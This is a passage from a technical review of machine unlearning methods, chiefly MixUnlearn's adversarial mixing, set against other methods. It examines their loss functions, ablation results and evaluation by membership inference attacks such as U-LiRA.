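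Hardness also increased during unlearning because fewer directions remained that served both aims. This is some reason to build mixtures against the current model, as MixUnlearn does, since the images at risk may change along the way.

### The generator and the two losses

MixUnlearn has two networks. The unlearner f starts as a copy of the original classifier and gradually forgets. The generator mixes an image to forget, x_i, with an image to keep, x_j. It takes the original classifier's features of both images and a random mixing ratio λ, and produces the mask that combines the images into x_mix. The generator has only 66,000 parameters, compared with 11.3 million in the ResNet-18 that does the unlearning.

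To judge an output, the method compares it with a target p for each source image. If the image has a label, p is that label. The comparison uses one minus the cosine similarity:

S(f(x), p) = 1 − cos(f(x), p)

S is 0 when the output matches the target and 1 when the two have nothing in common. For a single pair of images, the loss on the mixture is

L_mix = (1 − λ) S(f(x_mix), p_j) − (λ/τ) S(f(x_mix), p_i)

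The unlearner minimises this. The first term falls as the output approaches the retained image's class, and the term with the minus sign falls as the output moves away from the forgotten image's class. The temperature τ sets the weight of forgetting relative to retention. Because S cannot exceed 1, the reward for forgetting is bounded. In gradient ascent on cross-entropy, the reward is −ln p, which grows without bound as p, the probability of the correct class, approaches zero. Peng and colleagues found that this objective worked better than the other adversarial objectives they tried, which they attribute to the bound.

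For a batch, the formula becomes

L_mix = Σ_j log [ exp((1 − λ) S(f(x_mix), p_j)) / Σ_i exp(λ S(f(x_mix), p_i)/τ) ]

The generator minimises the negative of the same expression, using its own temperature, so its training favours masks that make the unlearner reveal the forgotten class and lose the retained one.

Because the generator and the unlearner use separate temperatures, their losses are not exact opposites. Peng and colleagues searched values from 0.05 to 5 for the generator and from 1 to 50 for the unlearner. Suppose λ = 0.5 and two images to forget have S values of 0.9 and 0.7. At a generator temperature of 0.05, the image with S = 0.9, which the output reveals less, gets 7.4 times the weight of the other, so the generator trains mainly on that image. At an unlearner temperature of 10, the weights differ by only 1 per cent, so the unlearner treats both images almost equally.

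The unlearner also needs a loss on the unmixed images. For a single pair it is

L_real = S(f(x_j), p_j) − S(f(x_i), p_i)/τ_real

and the unlearner minimises L_mix + ω L_real, where the weight ω is a setting between 0.5 and 30. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The program draws images from the forget set and the retain set, along with a mixing ratio.
2. The generator mixes each pair.
3. The program updates the unlearner on the mixtures and the unmixed images.
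4. On every fourth step, it freezes the unlearner and updates the generator.

Updating the generator less often saves time and keeps the generator from changing faster than the unlearner can adapt, a problem that Peng and colleagues describe with short update intervals.

The method can also run without labels, which matters if the original model trained on data that was mostly unlabelled. In that case the target p is the original classifier's own prediction q, made more decisive by a step called sharpening:

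p_k = q_k^(1/T) / Σ_m q_m^(1/T), with T = 0.3

Sharpening changes a prediction of (0.7, 0.3) to about (0.94, 0.06). If the original classifier was wrong about a retained image, sharpening also makes the wrong prediction more confident, and the unlearner then learns to preserve it.

### One pair worked through

Take a mixture with λ = 0.5 and a temperature of 1, and let the outputs be probabilities for the forgotten class and the retained class. The targets are p_i = (1, 0) and p_j = (0, 1). Suppose the unlearner's output is (0.6, 0.4), so the mixture still reveals the forgotten class. The cosine with p_i is 0.832 and the cosine with p_j is 0.555, which gives

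L_mix = 0.5 × 0.445 − 0.5 × 0.168 = 0.14

After some training, the output for the same mixture might be (0.1, 0.9):

L_mix = 0.5 × 0.006 − 0.5 × 0.890 = −0.44

The unlearner's updates push its output towards (0.1, 0.9) and beyond, to a minimum of −0.5 at (0, 1). The generator's updates change the mask, for example by showing more of the forgotten object, which moves the output back towards (0.6, 0.4) and leaves the unlearner with more to correct.

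A higher temperature makes the method more conservative. At τ = 10, the two losses are 0.21 and −0.04. Forgetting now has a tenth of the weight, so nearly all of the difference between the losses comes from the retained class.

If both images belong to the same class, their targets are identical. At λ = 0.5 and τ = 1, the two terms cancel whatever the output is, so the unlearner learns nothing from the pair. This is a small version of the conflict that Chen, Niu and colleagues describe. At τ = 10, the retention term outweighs the other, so training on the pair preserves the class.

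### What should the model answer on a mixture?

In plain mixup, the best output for this mixture would be (0.5, 0.5). In MixUnlearn, it is (0, 1) for any λ below 1, because λ changes only the strength of each term. The best output for a mixture of 90 per cent airplane and 10 per cent frog is therefore still "frog".

A retrained model might produce a different output. In Peng and colleagues' plot, the retrained model's features for airplanes lie between those for birds, deer, ships and trucks. Suppose it received a mixture of an airplane and a frog and assigned probabilities of 0.1 to airplane, 0.3 to frog and 0.6 to bird. The mixed loss for that output would be −0.15, much worse than the −0.44 for an output that assigns 0.9 to frog. To lower its loss, the unlearner would have to move away from the retrained model's output.

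The generator can make this worse. Peng and colleagues show one mixture, of an airplane and a frog at λ = 0.5, in which the airplane is clear and the frog is hard to make out. They suggest that such an image exposes the unlearner's failure to forget airplanes and to retain frogs. But training the model to label a visible airplane "frog" is close to giving airplanes random labels, which Dolgova and Stich identify as a cause of damage to the model's performance on similar images. MixUnlearn's generator loss also lacks the teacher term that AdAutoMix uses to discourage masks that hide an object.

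A linear model shows why the mixture's target matters. Suppose a retrained model gives a dog a score of 4 for "dog" and a forgotten cat a score of 1. Its score for an even mixture is 2.5. If training raises the mixture's score to 4 and keeps the dog at 4, the cat's score must also rise to 4, because the mixture's score is the average of the other two. Every new image that shares features with the cat then gets a wrong score too. In this model, a mixture repairs the damage only if its target matches the retrained model's score for it. A neural network has more freedom to treat the mixture and the cat separately, and the loss on real images also limits the harm, so experiments are needed to determine how far this applies to MixUnlearn.

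### A different aim from robustness

Like adversarial training, MixUnlearn alternates between searching for hard examples and training on them, but its purpose is to make a model forget data rather than resist attacks. Its generator has no perturbation budget. A mixture is hard if the unlearner's output on it still reveals information from the data to be forgotten and loses information from the data to be kept.

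Success is also measured differently. Higher robust accuracy is always better, but the best accuracy on a forget set is whatever the retrained model scores. If the forget set is a whole class, that score is zero, because the retrained model has never seen the label. In another of Peng and colleagues' tests, the forget set is 40 per cent of the images in five of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The retrained model still classifies 77.85 per cent of these deleted images correctly, so an unlearned model that scored 20 per cent would have forgotten too much.

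Even matching the average loss is not enough to make a model forget. Cheng and colleagues restored the model's ability to recognise the other fish while controlling only the average loss on aquarium fish. That average held steady, but the loss returned to near zero on some aquarium fish images and rose on others. The model again recognised 18.87 per cent of the training images it was supposed to have forgotten. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) therefore measures unlearning by the difference between the two models' outputs rather than by their losses.

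MixUnlearn has no retrained model for comparison during training, and neither of its losses is lowest when the model behaves like a retrained one. On a deleted image, L_real keeps decreasing as the probability of the true class falls, until that probability reaches zero. The temperatures, a low learning rate and a fixed number of epochs (40 on CIFAR-10) limit the forgetting. Peng and colleagues call the choice of when to stop an open question, because unlearning has no standard equivalent of the held-out validation set used for early stopping in ordinary training.

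## How much does the adversarial part improve forgetting?

In the published tests of MixUnlearn, training on mixtures helps a model forget one class and keep the others, but random mixtures give most of that benefit. The adversarial generator adds about one point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and less elsewhere. Its most consistent effect is to move the success rate of a membership inference attack closer to the rate against a retrained model. The case for the adversarial part therefore depends heavily on how well that attack measures forgetting.

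### Closeness to the retrained model

Peng and colleagues used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and a small network with two convolutional layers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In class removal, the forget set is every training image of one class. In data removal, it is 40 per cent of the training images in five of the ten classes. They ran each experiment with five random seeds and judged each method by how close its scores came to the retrained model's.

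The table gives their class-removal results in per cent, for methods that have access to the labels. "Attack" is the success rate of Shokri and colleagues' membership inference attack. NegGrad raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. SCRUB and T-S train the model on the outputs of other models, GLI adds noise to retained images, and LAF+R alters the network's internal features and then retrains for one epoch.

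| Method | CIFAR-10, retained classes | CIFAR-10, removed class | CIFAR-10, attack | SVHN, retained classes | SVHN, removed class | SVHN, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 86.80 | 0 | 67.98 | 94.20 | 0 | 59.63 |
| NegGrad | 58.48 | 0 | 51.53 | 77.12 | 5.98 | 53.22 |
| SCRUB | 34.12 | 0 | 49.89 | 20.33 | 0 | 64.21 |
| T-S | 86.31 | 5.20 | 46.98 | 92.89 | 7.86 | 48.97 |
| GLI | 84.82 | 47.28 | 73.03 | 93.44 | 63.22 | 86.10 |
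| LAF+R | 87.20 | 0.20 | 56.89 | 91.35 | 0 | 61.89 |
| MixUnlearn | 87.10 | 0 | 68.30 | 93.95 | 0 | 59.97 |

On the retained CIFAR-10 classes, MixUnlearn and LAF+R have similar accuracy, at 87.10 and 87.20 per cent, and the difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs of 0.7 to 0.8 points. Their attack scores differ more. MixUnlearn scores 68.30 per cent, close to the retrained model's 67.98, while LAF+R scores 56.89. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, MixUnlearn's accuracy on the retained classes is within about 0.1 points of the retrained model's.

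MixUnlearn and LAF+R differed less on data removal. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 85.99 per cent with MixUnlearn and 84.88 with LAF+R (retrained 86.99), with standard deviations above one point. On SVHN, the two methods were about equally close to the retrained model on all four measures. On MNIST, LAF+R was slightly closer to it in test accuracy. Peng and colleagues also made models forget images that had been deliberately mislabelled. In that test, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set was 82.13 per cent with MixUnlearn, 78.30 with LAF+R and 84.69 with retraining.

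Some of the baselines look unreliable. SCRUB was among the strongest methods tested in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), but here it leaves the model with only 34.12 per cent accuracy on the retained CIFAR-10 classes. Hayes and colleagues also describe SCRUB as comparing the unlearned model with the original one, while Peng and colleagues describe two teachers, one trained on each set. In data removal, a baseline that uses random labels has the same four averages on CIFAR-10 and SVHN to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

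### The ImageNet test

The largest test used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset than ImageNet. Peng and colleagues split ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into 40,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, which left about 40 training images for each of the 1,000 classes. For class removal they deleted 100 classes, and for data removal they deleted 80 per cent of the images in 500 classes. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

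| Method | Retained classes | Removed classes | Deleted images (data removal) | Test images (data removal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 78.17 | 0 | 58.63 | 72.58 |
| GLI | 74.78 | 30.41 | 69.24 | 68.14 |
| SCRUB | 76.45 | 24.08 | 76.41 | 69.31 |
| LAF+R | 76.47 | 23.25 | 87.13 | 75.64 |
| MixUnlearn | 76.91 | 1.51 | 68.27 | 74.23 |

MixUnlearn outperforms other methods most clearly on the removed classes. SCRUB and LAF+R keep almost the same accuracy on the retained classes but still correctly classify nearly a quarter of the images from the removed ones. MixUnlearn did less well at data removal, where it still classified 68.27 per cent of the deleted images correctly, almost ten percentage points more than the retrained model.

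The retrained model starts from the same ImageNet-21K weights, so this test covers only what the models learned from the 40,000 images. Peng and colleagues ran no ablation on ImageNet, so we can't tell from this result whether the generator, the mixing or the loss functions made the difference.

### Random and adversarial mixtures in class removal

The ablations on the four smaller data sets separate these parts to some extent. They use the version of MixUnlearn that relies on the original model's predictions instead of labels. One variant drops the loss on mixtures, L_mix, and trains only on unmixed images. Another keeps both losses but replaces the generator's mixtures with plain blends at a random ratio. The table shows test accuracy on the retained classes and the attack's success rate, both in per cent, with random ratios drawn at α = 0.75.

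| Data and measure | No mixtures | Random mixtures | Adversarial mixtures | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 82.15 | 85.42 | 86.32 | 86.80 |
| CIFAR-10, attack | 61.30 | 65.15 | 68.48 | 67.98 |
| SVHN, accuracy | 91.68 | 92.74 | 93.40 | 94.20 |
| SVHN, attack | 50.95 | 63.24 | 62.18 | 59.63 |
| MNIST, accuracy | 97.49 | 99.25 | 98.88 | 98.79 |
| MNIST, attack | 31.30 | 29.37 | 27.37 | 26.56 |
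| Fashion-MNIST, accuracy | 87.60 | 91.33 | 91.80 | 92.71 |
| Fashion-MNIST, attack | 38.04 | 36.33 | 38.07 | 38.04 |

On CIFAR-10, mixing raises accuracy by 4.17 points. Random mixtures account for 3.27 points, or about four fifths, and the generator adds the other 0.90. The generator's gain is about three times its standard error over five runs, so it is probably real.

Random mixtures give 62 per cent of the gain on SVHN and 89 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. The generator adds 0.66 points on SVHN and 0.47 on Fashion-MNIST, but accuracy with the generator varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so neither increase is distinguishable from chance.

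On MNIST, random mixtures give the highest accuracy, 0.46 points above the retrained model's. Peng and colleagues consider adversarial mixtures better because their accuracy is within 0.09 points of the retrained model's. But an owner who wants the model to keep working on the other nine digits would have little reason to prefer the lower accuracy.

With random mixing on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 85.01 per cent at α = 0.35 and 84.96 per cent at α = 1.5. This difference of 0.05 percentage points is about half the gain from the generator.

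Peng and colleagues make a larger claim for hard examples by comparing MixUnlearn with L-Mix, a baseline they built by adding plain mixup to an existing unlearning method. On CIFAR-10, L-Mix scored 82.34 per cent and MixUnlearn 86.32, but the two methods also use different losses. Random mixtures with MixUnlearn's losses scored 85.42, so about three of the four points come from the losses and less than one from the generator.

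The loss on unmixed images matters more than either kind of mixture. Without it, accuracy on the retained CIFAR-10 classes fell to 29.30 per cent. On SVHN, the generator brought the attack score 1.1 points closer to the retrained model's, while even sharpening the original model's predictions brought it 4.9 points closer.

### The same comparison in data removal

In data removal, accuracy on the deleted images is informative too. Peng and colleagues report the following percentages for the same three variants.

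| Data and measure | No mixtures | Random mixtures | Adversarial mixtures | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deleted images | 80.57 | 78.57 | 78.48 | 77.85 |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 84.62 | 84.70 | 84.82 | 86.99 |
| CIFAR-10, attack | 53.42 | 55.19 | 57.29 | 57.42 |
| SVHN, deleted images | 77.89 | 76.15 | 75.31 | 75.38 |
| SVHN, test images | 92.41 | 92.06 | 92.46 | 93.44 |
| SVHN, attack | 56.32 | 56.74 | 57.88 | 58.58 |
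| MNIST, deleted images | 99.86 | 95.62 | 97.78 | 98.83 |
| MNIST, test images | 98.96 | 97.12 | 98.13 | 99.13 |
| MNIST, attack | 48.04 | 46.32 | 48.11 | 49.63 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deleted images | 96.79 | 95.68 | 91.99 | 92.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST, test images | 88.56 | 88.68 | 88.76 | 90.45 |
| Fashion-MNIST, attack | 43.87 | 45.99 | 46.90 | 47.35 |

The three test accuracies on CIFAR-10 differ by at most 0.2 points, with standard deviations of about one point, so neither kind of mixing measurably changed general performance. On the deleted CIFAR-10 images, random mixtures brought accuracy two points closer to the retrained model's, and the generator brought it another 0.09 points closer.

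The generator helps most on Fashion-MNIST, where random mixtures leave accuracy on the deleted images 3.34 points too high and adversarial ones bring it within 0.35 points of the target. But both kinds of mixture lowered accuracy on the retained training images, from 94.45 per cent to 92.54 and 92.78, while the retrained model scored 96.34.

On MNIST, mixing reduced test accuracy. The variant without mixtures scored 98.96 per cent, close to the retrained model's 99.13. Random mixtures lowered the score to 97.12, and the generator recovered about half of that drop. Peng and colleagues write that the full method consistently outperforms the reduced versions, but this does not hold for test accuracy on MNIST.

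The generator's benefit is more consistent on the attack score. In all eight comparisons, across four data sets and both kinds of removal, adversarial mixtures bring the score 0.9 to 2.3 points closer to the retrained model's than random mixtures do. For data removal on CIFAR-10, the score rises from 55.19 per cent with random mixtures to 57.29 per cent with adversarial ones, a difference nearly four times its standard error. This rise is an improvement because the target is the retrained model's 57.42 per cent, not the lowest possible score.

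### Is it the search or the mask?

Replacing MixUnlearn's generator with random blends removes both the learned mask and the adversarial objective, so the 0.90-point difference on CIFAR-10 is their joint effect. The adversarial objective's share is unknown because Peng and colleagues did not include the matching control, a generator trained to help the unlearner. In ordinary classification, AutoMix, which learns masks that produce easy mixtures, already gave most of AdAutoMix's advantage over plain mixup.

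Tuning could also favour the full method. Peng and colleagues list five values of α, five generator temperatures, nine temperatures for the unlearner's two losses and five loss weights, which allow up to 2,500 combinations. The random version has no generator temperature to tune. The paper describes no separate validation data for choosing settings, and its sensitivity analysis uses accuracy on the test set. If the settings were chosen by closeness to the retrained model, some of that closeness comes from the tuning, which could not be done the same way in practice because there would be no retrained model to compare against.

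### How much was there to forget?

The original ResNets trained for only 20 epochs at a low learning rate. In the data-removal test, the retrained ResNets reached 86.99 per cent test accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 94.5 per cent for Guo and colleagues' models, which were trained without mixup.

The models also fit their training images less well than new ones. On SVHN, the retrained model classified 83.70 per cent of the retained training images correctly and 93.44 per cent of the test images. Peng and colleagues attribute this to random crops and flips, which make the training images harder. That is a reasonable explanation, but it leaves open how far the models had memorised individual images, which matters because memorised images are harder to forget. Dolgova and Stich's retrained model, by contrast, classified 99.9 per cent of its training images correctly.

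The original model's attack score would help settle this, but the main results tables don't include it. If an attack did only slightly better against the original model than against the retrained one, there was little for unlearning to remove.

The reference models also trained twice as long as the originals, for 40 epochs instead of 20 (20 instead of 10 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST). Part of the difference between the two may therefore come from longer training. MixUnlearn trains for up to 40 more epochs on data that includes the retain set, which could bring a model closer to the reference without any forgetting.

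Plain fine-tuning on the retain set is therefore an important baseline, but Peng and colleagues did not test it. *CoUn* (2025) found that when a model has to forget the truck class, all the methods it compares, including fine-tuning alone, leave only a small gap to the retrained model. It concludes that removing a class is relatively easy because the forget and retain sets overlap so little. Mixing improves accuracy most in class removal, the easier of the two tasks.

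### What the attack score measures

Shokri and colleagues' attack dates from 2016. The attacker trains substitute models on similar data, records their outputs on images they did and did not train on, and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. The attacker then uses this one classifier on every image. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also scores unlearning by how far this attack's success differs from its success against a retrained model.

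The attack's success rate is hard to interpret when a whole class is removed. Against models retrained without that class, it was 67.98 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 26.56 per cent on MNIST. Neither figure can reflect memory of the removed images, because these models never saw them. The figures probably show how the attack's classifier, trained on outputs for familiar classes, labels outputs for an unfamiliar one.

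In *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) left such scores out of their class-removal results for a related reason. They call the score uninformative in this case because their attack separates forget-set images from test images, and deleting an entire class makes the two easy to distinguish however well the unlearning worked.

Comparing each score with that of the retrained model partly answers this objection, because both models are tested on the same unfamiliar class. But two models can reach the same average in different ways. On Fashion-MNIST, the variant without mixtures matched the retrained model's attack score of 38.04 per cent, although its accuracy on the retained classes was five points below the retrained model's.

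A model can also reveal that a class was removed through the probabilities it assigns to the remaining classes. A model retrained without airplanes tends to classify an airplane image by spreading its probability over similar classes, such as birds and ships. An unlearned model may assign zero probability to "airplane" but distribute the rest quite differently. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, built an attack that uses the probabilities of these similar classes and found existing unlearning methods vulnerable to it on several data sets. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's dissertation, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), explains that earlier tests missed this because researchers designed them for removing random subsets of the data.

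This attack is especially relevant to MixUnlearn because MixUnlearn's loss on mixtures can favour outputs that a retrained model would not produce. This kind of leak can occur even when accuracy on the removed class is zero.

A network's outputs also don't show all the information that remains inside it. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) found that gradient ascent, random labels and SalUn leave much of the information they are meant to remove in a model's internal features, in all three network designs tested. For MixUnlearn, the only evidence on internal features is Peng and colleagues' visual comparison of clusters.

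### U-LiRA, a test for each example

Hayes and colleagues argue that using a single classifier for all images makes an attack too weak, because some images are much easier to learn than others. Suppose a model's score for the correct class averages 4 on an easy image it never saw and 5 on the same image after unlearning. For a hard image, the averages are −1 and 0. Each score has a standard deviation of 0.5. The best single cut-off for both images is right 67 per cent of the time. Separate cut-offs, at 4.5 and −0.5, raise this to 84 per cent.

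Their test, U-LiRA, adapts an earlier likelihood-ratio attack to unlearning and fits a separate rule to each image. In its basic form, the attacker:

1. trains many models on random data sets that include the image, and makes each of them forget it
2. trains matching models without the image
3. records for every model the score φ = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability for the correct class
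4. fits a normal distribution to the scores of the unlearned models, with mean μ_u and standard deviation σ_u, and another to those of the retrained models, with μ_r and σ_r
5. computes the score φ of the model under test and compares the two distributions at that point

With N for the density of the normal distribution, the probability that the model once trained on the image is

P = N(φ; μ_u, σ_u²) / (N(φ; μ_u, σ_u²) + N(φ; μ_r, σ_r²))

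For the easy image, a score of 4.8 gives P = 0.77, so the attacker guesses that the model had trained on it. After perfect unlearning, the two distributions are the same, so P is 0.5 for every image.

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18s on random halves of CIFAR-10, without crops or flips. They then made 40 unlearned versions of each model, each with a different set of 200 images from one class removed by unlearning, for a total of 10,240 unlearned models. They used half of these to build the attack and the rest to test it, with 128 models per image for each distribution.

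Before unlearning, both U-LiRA and the strongest of the older attacks were more than 78 per cent accurate. Against the best unlearning methods, the older attack's accuracy fell below 55 per cent, which looks like nearly complete forgetting. U-LiRA was generally more accurate, and Hayes and colleagues conclude that the usual attacks substantially overestimate the privacy that unlearning provides. Unlearning made some forgotten images safer and others more exposed. Two leading methods also made more than half of the retain-set images easier to identify.

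MixUnlearn's generator raises the average attack score for CIFAR-10 data removal from 55.19 to 57.29 per cent, almost exactly the retrained model's figure, but this average could hide errors in opposite directions on different images. U-LiRA would detect such errors because it compares the unlearned and retrained models image by image. It is also well suited to data removal, since the retrained model can still recognise the removed images' classes.

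*Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) bounds the accuracy of attacks in such a test. In the bound's simplest form, if no output is more than c times as likely from one kind of model as from the other, even the best attack is right at most c/2 of the time. With c = 1.1, the limit is 55 per cent. An attack that is right 60 per cent of the time therefore proves that some outputs are at least 1.2 times as likely from one kind of model as from the other.

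Passing U-LiRA would still not be conclusive, because it tests randomly chosen images. When *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) tested the most vulnerable images instead, most approximate methods could not closely match retraining.

One obstacle to running these tests on MixUnlearn is the compute they require. *Attribute-to-Delete* used a less compute-intensive version of U-LiRA with 50 models and 40 forget sets for each, which still requires 2,000 unlearning runs. For MixUnlearn, every run would include training a generator. Peng and colleagues have released their code, so other groups could run this test and the missing control with a cooperative generator. *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning and related methods, cites MixUnlearn, but no independent replication of the experiments appears to have been published.

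## Do other unlearning studies support mixing or adversarial examples?

MixUnlearn combines mixing with adversarial examples, and several studies have tested one without the other. Random mixing has had uneven results. In a study of medical images, it brought the unlearned model closer to the retrained one on brain scans but further from it on skin images. Adversarial examples have done better, especially when the retain set is unavailable, but the methods tested use them differently from MixUnlearn.

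### Mixing images across hospitals

In federated learning, several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends the new parameters to a server, which averages them. A hospital that leaves the group may want the influence of its images removed from the model.

*Image Feature Fusion-based Federated Client Unlearning (FCU)* (Shen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) adds plain mixup to an existing unlearning method, FCU. FCU trains the shared model so that its internal features for the leaving hospital's images become less like its earlier ones and more like those of a weaker model that was never trained on the images. The new version first mixes each image to forget with an image from another hospital, giving the image to forget a weight of λ. If λ is above 0.5, training pulls the blend's features towards the weaker model's. Otherwise it pulls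 them towards the original model's, to preserve what the model had learned. The remaining hospitals then train the result for ten more rounds.

The experiments used five simulated hospitals. The table gives results as percentages. The error on forgotten images should be close to the retrained model's.

| Method | Brain scans, test accuracy | Brain scans, error on forgotten | Skin images, test accuracy | Skin images, error on forgotten |
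|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 86.84 | 6.59 | 79.98 | 29.95 |
| Retrained model | 85.52 | 12.28 | 81.52 | 35.37 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 86.11 | 7.25 | 80.52 | 30.49 |
| FCU | 86.40 | 11.37 | 81.67 | 34.45 |
| FCU with mixup | 85.26 | 12.40 | 79.03 | 38.23 |

On brain scans, mixup narrows the gap to the retrained model from 0.9 to 0.12 points but lowers test accuracy by 1.1 points. On skin images, it widens the gap from 0.9 to 2.86 points and lowers test accuracy by 2.6 points. It also raises the error on retained skin images from 8.22 to 11.62 per cent, compared with 5.40 per cent for the retrained model.

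Shen and colleagues tried four mixing frequencies, and this pattern held at all of them. The gap was at most 0.52 points on brain scans, smaller than FCU's, and at least 1.93 points on skin images, larger than FCU's. The strength of mixing matters more. Raising α from 0.2 to 2 on brain scans lowered the error on forgotten images to 9.9 per cent, further from the target than FCU's. The tables don't show how much results varied between runs, so it is hard to know how much of the 0.8-point improvement on brain scans is due to chance.

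The comparison also does not separate the effect of blending from the effect of adding retained images. FCU's own unlearning step uses only images to forget, and Shen and colleagues did not test it with unmixed retained images added. At α = 0.2, about a third of the blends are at least 90 per cent retained image, and training on them is close to ordinary training to preserve the model's behaviour on the retain set. Shen and colleagues adopt Peng and colleagues' explanation that blends represent the region where the forget and retain sets overlap, but do not test it separately.

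There is also a practical difficulty, because the leaving hospital needs images from the other hospitals, and federated learning is meant to avoid sharing them. Shen and colleagues suggest that it could use similar images of its own instead. In their experiments, however, all of its images are in the forget set, so it would have none left to use.

### Mixing for cheaper retraining, and mixing words

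*Dynamically Selected Mixup Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents DSMixup, an older method that uses mixup to save computation. It builds on Bourtoule and colleagues' approach to exact unlearning, which splits the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each, so a deletion requires retraining only one model. DSMixup mixes the shards into a smaller number, which leaves less to retrain. Because DSMixup forgets data by retraining, it offers no evidence on whether blends protect the knowledge a model should keep.

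Researchers have also applied mixing to text-to-image diffusion models, where they aim to erase a concept, such as a celebrity's face, so that prompts for it no longer work. *Unlearn in Context* (Pham, Truong and colleagues, 2026) starts from UCE, a method that edits the weights linking words to image content so that the erased name produces what a neutral phrase would, while the output for other concepts stays steady.

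Pham and colleagues blend the embeddings of the erased name, the lists of numbers that represent its words, with those of related phrases such as "a man" or "an actor":

λe_i + (1 − λ)c_i

Here e_i is the embedding at position i of the name, and c_i is the matching part of a related phrase. The program averages this over several phrases and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. It also adds the related phrases to the list of concepts to preserve.

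They used this to erase ten celebrities. A vision-language model then scored how closely the generated faces resembled the intended person, from 0 to 100. The score should be low for erased celebrities and high for the others.

| Version | Erased celebrities | Other celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| UCE, no mixing | 4.48 | 31.42 |
| λ = 0.999 | 2.83 | 24.40 |
| λ = 0.99 | 2.79 | 23.00 |
| λ = 0.95 | 3.05 | 15.37 |
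| λ = 0.9 | 2.53 | 13.10 |
| λ = 0.8 | 2.46 | 10.07 |

Their preferred setting is λ = 0.999, which is almost no mixing. Heavier mixing erases slightly more but does much more damage to images of other celebrities. Even at 0.999, the score for other celebrities is seven points below plain UCE's, although an image-similarity measure improves from 62.90 to 66.92. For the video-game character Mario, the mixed version erased less than plain UCE (26.58 against 21.78 on the same kind of score, where lower means more erased).

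Adversarial training looks more useful in the same paper. Pham and colleagues used AdvUnlearn, which trains on adversarially perturbed inputs, to remove five kinds of object. It erased the target object in 100 per cent of cases, and the model still drew the objects it should have kept in 45.9 per cent. For ESD, a standard method without adversarial training, the figures were 89.1 and 47.0 per cent. AdvUnlearn therefore erased more thoroughly with about the same collateral damage. Changing the prompts reduced that damage. When each training pair put the erased object and its neutral replacement in the same context, AdvUnlearn's retention rate rose to 73.2 per cent, and it still erased the target in 98.8 per cent of cases.

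### Training on the nearest adversarial example

*AMUN* (Adversarial Machine UNlearning) uses adversarial examples but no mixing. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025) note that when the forget set is a random sample of the data, a model retrained without it still classifies most of the deleted images correctly, but less confidently than the images it trained on. Unlearning should therefore lower the original model's confidence on the forget set to the level of unseen images, without changing most of its predictions.

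For each image x in the forget set, with label y, the program:

1. runs PGD with 50 steps and a small budget, here a limit on the total length of the perturbation
2. doubles the budget and tries again until the model gives a wrong answer, y_adv
3. stores the perturbed image x_adv with the wrong label y_adv

It then fine-tunes the model on the stored examples together with the forget set and, if available, the retain set, both with their correct labels. This reverses adversarial training, where the perturbed image keeps its correct label.

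Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues give two reasons why training on wrong labels does little harm here, though it usually damages a model. The model already predicts y_adv at x_adv, so the new example is consistent with what it has learned. Also, x_adv is much closer to x than any other training image is, so the decision boundary changes only locally.

To see how confidence falls, suppose there are two classes and the model's score is 2 at the image, which means 88 per cent confidence, and about 0 at the adversarial example, just across the boundary. If the network is smooth enough that the difference of 2 between such close points cannot grow, fine-tuning can only lower both scores together. The compromise is 1 at the image and −1 at the adversarial example, which reduces confidence in the correct class to 73 per cent but keeps the answer right. The argument depends on smoothness, because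 a network that could make its boundary steeper could fit both points and remain confident.

Their theorem contains the same condition. It covers one example and one gradient step, for a loss that is convex in the parameters. With θ_o, θ′ and θ_u for the parameters of the original, unlearned and retrained models,

‖θ′ − θ_u‖² ≤ ‖θ_o − θ_u‖² + (2/β)(Lδ − C)

where δ is the distance from x to x_adv, L limits how fast the loss can change with the input, and β limits how fast its gradient changes with the parameters. C combines the losses of the three models at the two points. The bound guarantees progress towards the retrained model only if C exceeds Lδ. One requirement for this is that x_adv also misleads the retrained model, at least to some extent. Deep networks are not convex in their parameters, so the theorem is more useful as a list of what should help, such as close adversarial examples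 and a smooth model, than as a guarantee.

The ablation is stronger evidence. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues replaced the adversarial examples with four substitutes: the original image with the label y_adv, the original image with another wrong label, the adversarial image with another wrong label, and a random point at the same distance with the label y_adv. All four lowered test accuracy more than the adversarial examples did, especially without the retain set. Both the direction of the perturbation and the matching label therefore matter. The model stayed fairly accurate even when it was fine-tuned only on the adversarial examples, all of which were mislabelled.

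### How well AMUN withstands membership attacks

*Not All Wrong is Bad*, the version of the paper published at ICML, reports that current membership inference attacks do no better than guessing after a model unlearns a random tenth of CIFAR-10 with AMUN. The attack used, RMIA, compares the model with 128 reference models, half of which trained on the image in question. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random forgotten image as more likely to be training data than a random unseen one, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

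The table shows results for a ResNet-18, in per cent. The last three columns are for methods that had only the forget set.

| Method | Forgotten images | Test images | Attack | Forgotten, no retain set | Test, no retain set | Attack, no retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 94.49 | 94.33 | 50.00 | 94.49 | 94.33 | 50.00 |
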